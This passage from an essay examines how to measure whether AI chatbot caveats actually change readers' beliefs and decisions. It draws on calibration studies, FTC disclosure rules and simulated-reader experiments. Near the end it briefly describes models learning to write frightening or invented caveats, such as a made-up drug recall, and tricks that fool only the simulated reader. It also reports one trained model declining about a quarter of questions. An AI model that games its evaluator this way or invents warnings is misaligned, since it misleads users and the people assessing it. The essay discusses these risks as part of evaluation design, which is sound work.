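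The trained model also hedges a lot. Its sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne has a statement of confidence in nearly every sentence. The test didn't show whether anyone would read several pages of this or still notice the hedges by the end.

A related method rewards a model when a listener accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had one model answer trivia questions and a second model, the listener, decide whether to accept each answer. They blanked out the answer itself, so the listener had to judge by the surrounding wording. The training treated accepting a wrong answer as the worst outcome and rejecting a right one as the second worst.

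Five people then judged answers from a small model before and after this training. On questions they couldn't already answer, they accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before training and 17 of 41 after, while their acceptance of right answers barely changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37. This is close to what a good caveat should do, but the test was small, and some of the improvement may have come from the model declining to answer. In automated tests, the trained model gave no answer to about 25% of questions, up from 1% before training.

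The training also made the model more emphatic when its confidence was high. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave its reason as "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that people might find this annoying.

### What a prominent caveat is worth

Belief matters mainly because people act on it, so an evaluation should also score decisions. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 10 of the 80 right ones had a specific caveat. Suppose readers accept 80% of answers without a caveat, 76% of those with a caveat buried at the end, and 40% of those with a prominent caveat. These invented rates are what we would see if one reader in ten noticed the buried caveat and everyone noticed the prominent one.

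| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caveat | 16 | 64 | 68 |
| Buried caveat | 15.4 | 63.6 | 68.2 |
| Prominent caveat | 10 | 60 | 70 |

Presence scoring gives both designs the same score because the same 25 answers have the caveat in each. But the prominent caveat is ten times as effective as the buried one. It stops readers from accepting 6 wrong answers, compared with 0.6 for the buried caveat, though it also leads them to reject 4 right answers, compared with 0.4.

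Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how costly errors are. Let c be the harm from accepting a wrong answer, measured so that rejecting a right one does 1 unit of harm. Then:

value of the caveat = drop in acceptance × (c × wrong answers with the caveat − right answers with the caveat)

The part in brackets is 15c − 10 for both designs, so each is worthwhile when c is above two-thirds. This threshold depends only on targeting. The size of the gain also depends on salience, which determines how much acceptance drops, by 0.04 for the buried caveat and 0.40 for the prominent one. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the buried caveat is worth 5.6 units and the prominent one 56.

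Making a badly targeted caveat more prominent increases the harm it does. If the chatbot put the caveat on 5 wrong answers and 20 right ones, the caveat would be worthwhile only if c were above 4, the same threshold as for a general notice on all 100 answers. With c at 1, the net loss would be 0.6 units for the buried version and 6 for the prominent one. A developer should check that its caveats are on the answers that need them before making them more prominent.

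The formula assumes that a caveat lowers acceptance equally for right and wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "I'm not sure" lowered acceptance more for wrong answers than for right ones, perhaps because some readers checked or already knew something about the subject. That would make the caveat worthwhile at an even lower c. A very alarming design could do the opposite by making people reject everything without thinking. An evaluation should therefore measure the drop in acceptance separately for right and wrong answers.

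### What consumer law asks of a disclosure

Advertising regulators have long dealt with disclosures that are present but useless. *Guidelines for Effective Disclaimers*, part of a legal treatise, quotes US Supreme Court Justice Hugo Black on advertisements that are "models of clarity" about a product's attractions and "models of obscurity" about its drawbacks. He wrote that disclaimers in small, inconspicuous parts of a long description generally don't protect consumers.

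The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, requires disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous". The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define this as hard to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. A visual disclosure should stand out through its size, contrast, location and time on screen, and an online disclosure should be unavoidable.

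In the guides' examples, an influencer's disclosure fails if people can see the endorsement immediately but must click "more" to see the disclosure. Small white text shown for five seconds on a light background also fails. A disclosure that is clear on a computer but not on a phone is inadequate, because some people will see it on a phone. If an advertisement targets older people, the FTC judges the disclosure from their point of view, including that of people with poorer sight, hearing or memory.

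These guides are the FTC's interpretation of endorsement law, so they don't directly govern caveats on AI answers. But by the same reasoning, the notice that Google put behind "Show more" on its health summaries would fail. Under the guides, nothing else in a message should contradict or weaken the disclosure either. "I'm not sure" followed by four confident paragraphs might fail that test, even if the caveat is in large type.

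In guidance on online advertising, the FTC (2013) advised companies to put a limit in the claim itself where practical, rather than in a separate disclosure. The chatbot would tell the man with the sore back, "A day or two of ibuprofen is fine if your kidneys are healthy," instead of mentioning kidneys two paragraphs later, so he would be unlikely to read the claim without the caveat.

Researchers in advertising disputes use copy tests to find out what consumers understand. They show people an advertisement and ask what it told them. A control group sees a version without the disputed claim or disclosure, because some people will give a particular answer whatever they see. Suppose 64 of 100 people who see the ibuprofen answer with a buried caveat say it described the drug as safe for everyone. If 70 of 100 people who see the answer without the caveat say the same, the caveat changed the understanding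 of only about six people, not of all 36 who answered differently.

Companies also have a legal reason to care about the result. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The case suggests that accurate text elsewhere on a site is a poor defence, although it was not about a caveat.

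A copy test usually measures what people understood from a single viewing. An AI caveat also has to keep working after people have read a thousand answers, without making them unwilling to accept good advice.

### A test with and without the caveat

Evaluators could combine the copy test's control group with the measures used in reliance experiments. They would take a model's real answers, some right and some wrong, and copy each one that has a caveat, removing only the caveat. A third version could put the same caveat beside the claim it qualifies or in larger type. Each participant would see each question once, with a randomly chosen version of the answer.

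The score for the caveat is then a simple difference:

caveat's score = readers' average Brier score without it − readers' average Brier score with it

A caveat that changes nothing scores about zero, however well worded, and a harmful one scores below zero. Evaluators can calculate the same difference for decisions, using several values of c so they don't have to agree on a single cost of error.

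Evaluators should also report how well readers do with the complete answer. Otherwise a developer could increase the difference between readers' results with and without the caveat by exaggerating more in the rest of the answer, so that readers would do worse once the caveat was removed.

Removing "probably" from "It is probably 1912" changes the claim to "It is 1912", and comparing the two tests whether "probably" helps. But if the hedge contains a fact, such as the risk to people with kidney disease, removing it takes out information as well as doubt. To separate the two effects, an evaluation could add a version that states the fact without expressing doubt.

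The sample should include answers that never had a caveat, because people may trust those more once they have seen caveats on others. It also needs many wrong answers to be informative. If the model is wrong 5% of the time but half the test answers are wrong, evaluators should weight the results back to 5% before calculating the caveat's value. Seeing so many errors might still make participants more suspicious than they would be in real life, so a separate group could see errors at the normal rate.

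Participants need a realistic reason to read. Evaluators could ask them to decide what to tell a relative about ibuprofen, pay them a small bonus for a good decision, and let them scroll, skim and stop when they like. The instructions shouldn't mention caveats. If half of the product's users are on phones, half of the participants should be too.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Belief | Ask how likely the answer is to be right |
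| Attempted checking | Log clicks, searches and time spent |
| Successful checking | See whether the person found the error |
| Final decision | Record what the person chose, with a bonus for choosing well |
| Delayed recall | Ask a surprise question the next day about any limits or warnings |

Asking for a probability can make people doubt an answer, so evaluators should ask for it after the decision, or ask only some participants. The distinction between attempted and successful checking follows Blanchard and colleagues, who also describe a study of 77 people whose behaviour showed how much they relied on a chatbot. Participants who relied on it too heavily were more likely to paste whole paragraphs and to skip reading the task properly. Evaluators can use records of such behaviour to work out why a caveat failed, which they can't tell from the final decision alone.

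Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants judged AI advisers to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their final decisions about donating money did not differ. This may be partly because the two kinds of adviser recommended nearly the same amounts, about £37 and £36. An evaluator who looked only at the ratings would still have wrongly expected the decisions to differ.

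Delayed recall matters because people often use advice later. The man may read about ibuprofen on Monday and take it on Friday, remembering "ibuprofen is fine" but not the part about kidneys. Band and colleagues define calibration in terms of questions a reader meets later, but the readers in their study had the paragraph in front of them. Evaluators could ask readers for the probability again the next day to measure how much doubt is left. They should also ask the recall question of people who saw no caveat, since some people remember labels they never saw.

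The test should then continue for a week or more, with the usual footer on every answer, to see whether the caveat still works once it is familiar. Evaluators also have to decide whether to tell participants which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reliance on AI advice was 83% on the first trial of one experiment and fell only with feedback about the right answers. Even then, it fell close to chance only when people were already very confident in their own answer and the feedback showed that the AI was consistently unhelpful. Chatbot users seldom get such clear feedback, so the main group should get none until the end. A second group could get feedback after each answer, to show whether people can learn to use the caveat.

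A comparison group without AI would also be useful. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some researchers compare people's decisions with and without AI help. If people decide better without an AI answer than with a caveated one, the caveat hasn't stopped the answer from making their decisions worse.

### Simulated readers

Recruiting people for every new version of a model is slow, so evaluators will want to use AI readers instead. Band and colleagues' results give some support for this, since their fully trained model's calibration error was 0.108 with simulated readers and 0.116 with people. But agreement on individual paragraphs was weaker. Claude's estimates of confidence had a correlation of 0.63 with people's, compared with 0.89 between one person and another.

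A more direct test gives less reason for confidence. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) repeated the *Rel-A.I.* game with language models as players. Players in this game see only the opening words of a reply. The table shows average results across five subjects for people and for the two models whose results were closest to theirs.

| Wording | People relied on it | Mistral Small relied on it | Qwen 72B relied on it |
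|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, such as "I'm certain it's" | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Moderate, such as "I think it's" | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Weak, such as "I'm not sure it's" | 9% | 11% | 0% |

Both models put the three kinds of wording in the right order, but the wording changed their reliance much less than it changed people's. Going from strong to weak wording lowered people's reliance by 77 points and Mistral Small's by 32. An evaluator who used Mistral Small as the reader would underestimate the effect of "I'm not sure" by more than half.

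Mistral Small's predictions were off by an average of 22.5 points across all 15 combinations of subject and wording. Wang and Hu estimate that a second study with the same number of people would differ from the first by about 2.5 points. Predicting the overall human average for every combination would have been off by 27.2 points, less than Qwen 72B's 30.9. The models were even worse at predicting how reliance varied between subjects such as mathematics and law.

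Giving the models different personalities did not solve the problem. It brought one small model's overall rates closer to people's but made its differences between subjects less accurate. Small format changes also mattered, as swapping which option was labelled A and which B moved the models' rates by 4 to 8 points on average.

None of these were leading models, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the best current models may imitate people better. The comparison also covers only one kind of task. But it shows that an evaluator can't assume a simulated reader is accurate just because its answers look sensible.

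A simulated reader can also overstate how much training reduces acceptance of right answers. In *LACIE*, the simulated reader accepted 76% of the small model's right answers before training and 55% after, while the share that people accepted hardly changed.

The biggest weakness of simulated readers is that they don't skim. A language model processes the whole text, including the last sentence of a long page, and it doesn't start ignoring a footer after seeing it a thousand times. Band and colleagues argue that a small model can play the reader because reading "is not a fundamentally hard task". That is fair if the task is to find a stated percentage and use it, but most caveats fail earlier, because people don't look at them.

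Simulated readers could still help evaluators discard obviously confusing hedges before people see them, and help a chatbot predict where its readers will go wrong. In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), a model writes a note about a passage, answers a question using only the note, and forecasts whether that answer will be right. The Brier score measures how accurate the forecast is. Because the same model writes and reads the note, the simulated reader may share assumptions with the writer that a human reader would not.

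### Checklists for salience

A checklist is cheaper still, and it covers the part that simulated readers miss. The FTC's criteria would translate easily into questions about an AI answer:

- Is the caveat on the same screen as the claim, without a click or a scroll?
- Is its type as large and as dark as the claim's?
- Does it come before or directly beside the claim?
- Is it still there on a phone, and when software reads the answer aloud?
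- Does it look different from the notice that appears with every answer?

A program could answer most of these questions from a screenshot or the page's code. The grey footer would score badly, and the hedge about kidneys would score well if it were in the same sentence as the advice.

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether scores on such a checklist predict what chatbot users notice, so any weighting of the questions would be guesswork. Even a perfect checklist would cover only the early steps, and people can notice a warning without following it, as most did with the label on the filing cabinet. A caveat that scores well may therefore still fail, though a low score is a good reason to fix the design.

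Developers could use the cheap methods, the checklist and simulated readers, on every version and run tests with people when the model, the wording or the layout changes substantially. They could also use the results from the human tests to judge how far to trust those methods next time.

### What it would cost

Human tests don't have to be very large if they look for effects big enough to matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 80% to 40%, a study needs about 20 judgements per version. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 300 per version, and detecting one from 80% to 76% takes about 1,700. These figures assume that judgements are independent, so a study that collects several from each person would need somewhat more.

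Band and colleagues paid $0.85 per task and allowed three minutes for each. At that rate, 600 judgements would cost about $500, a trivial sum for a company that trains large models. Bringing people back the next day, following them for weeks, and recruiting patients or older users would cost far more. But if a caveat needs thousands of judgements to show any effect, it is probably not protecting many people, and a developer can learn that from a small study.

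Testing a model without human users can also miss problems that appear when people use it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of medical cases. Members of the public using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources.

### Whose reading counts

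An average can hide a caveat's failure with some readers. If a caveat lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 40% for half of the readers and does nothing for the other half, the average of 60% looks like moderate success for everyone. The readers it doesn't help may also be the ones who need it most. Research cited by Blanchard and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, partly because they are more likely to see it as magical.

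The FTC judges a disclosure from the viewpoint of its intended audience, and this approach would also work for AI caveats. An evaluator could report separate results for groups such as new users, older people and those with poor English, and require the caveat to help each group the product serves.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* builds these differences into the score. It gives each answer a spread of probabilities that readers might form, rather than a single probability, and penalises a misleading answer more heavily when readers agree. Oddly, this can penalise right answers more than wrong ones. Wrong answers that readers on average thought 66% likely to be right, but disagreed about, got a penalty of 0.49, while right answers that they thought 45% likely to be right, with more agreement, got 0.55. If the concern is harm, the wrong answers look worse, because many readers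 believed them. The "readers" were three small language models, so their disagreements may not resemble those between people.

The company that trains a model often doesn't design the app, which can hide a good caveat behind a "Show more" button, so it may seem unfair to blame the model when users miss it. Evaluators can separate the model's effect from the app's by testing the same answers in a plain standard layout and in the real app. If the caveat lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 40 points in the standard layout but only 4 in the app, the app is the problem. If it lowers acceptance by 4 points in both, the problem is probably the caveat's wording or its place in the answer. The model's developer can take responsibility for the result in the standard layout, and the app's owner for the result in the app, which is the only one users experience.

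### Caveats that frighten people

Once developers train models on readers' reactions, the models may learn to write alarming caveats. With a caveat like "This advice could kill you", people would accept fewer wrong answers, so a score that counted only accepted wrong answers would reward it.

A proper scoring rule gives some protection against exaggerated caveats because it also penalises doubt about right answers. Of the 25 answers with a caveat in the example, 10 were right. If readers stay 90% sure of all 25, their average Brier score on them is 0.49, where lower is better. A caveat that lowers their confidence to 40% gives 0.24, the best score that any single level of confidence can achieve. A frightening caveat that lowers it to 10% gives 0.33. That is worse than 0.24 but still better than 0.49, so training might reinforce the frightening caveat if the model never produced the accurate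 one.

*LACIE* deliberately uses a reward that treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one. That may suit questions about drug doses, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit products where usefulness matters more than safety. On a separate set of questions about common misconceptions, the training raised one model's truthfulness score from 0.27 to 0.55 but lowered its informativeness score from 0.99 to 0.90.

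Models can also learn tricks that work only on the simulated reader. Band and colleagues penalize the model when its writing drifts too far from how it wrote before the second step of training, which makes such tricks less likely but doesn't rule them out. A stronger safeguard is to test the finished model on people whose reactions played no part in its training, and to keep testing long enough to see whether a frightening caveat loses its effect.

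A score based only on readers' beliefs would not detect a false caveat. A chatbot could lower readers' confidence in a wrong answer by inventing a recall of the drug, and the Brier score would improve. Evaluators therefore have to check the caveat's claims as carefully as the answer's. They should also count harms that readers' probability estimates don't capture, such as the hour a healthy man spends worrying about his kidneys.
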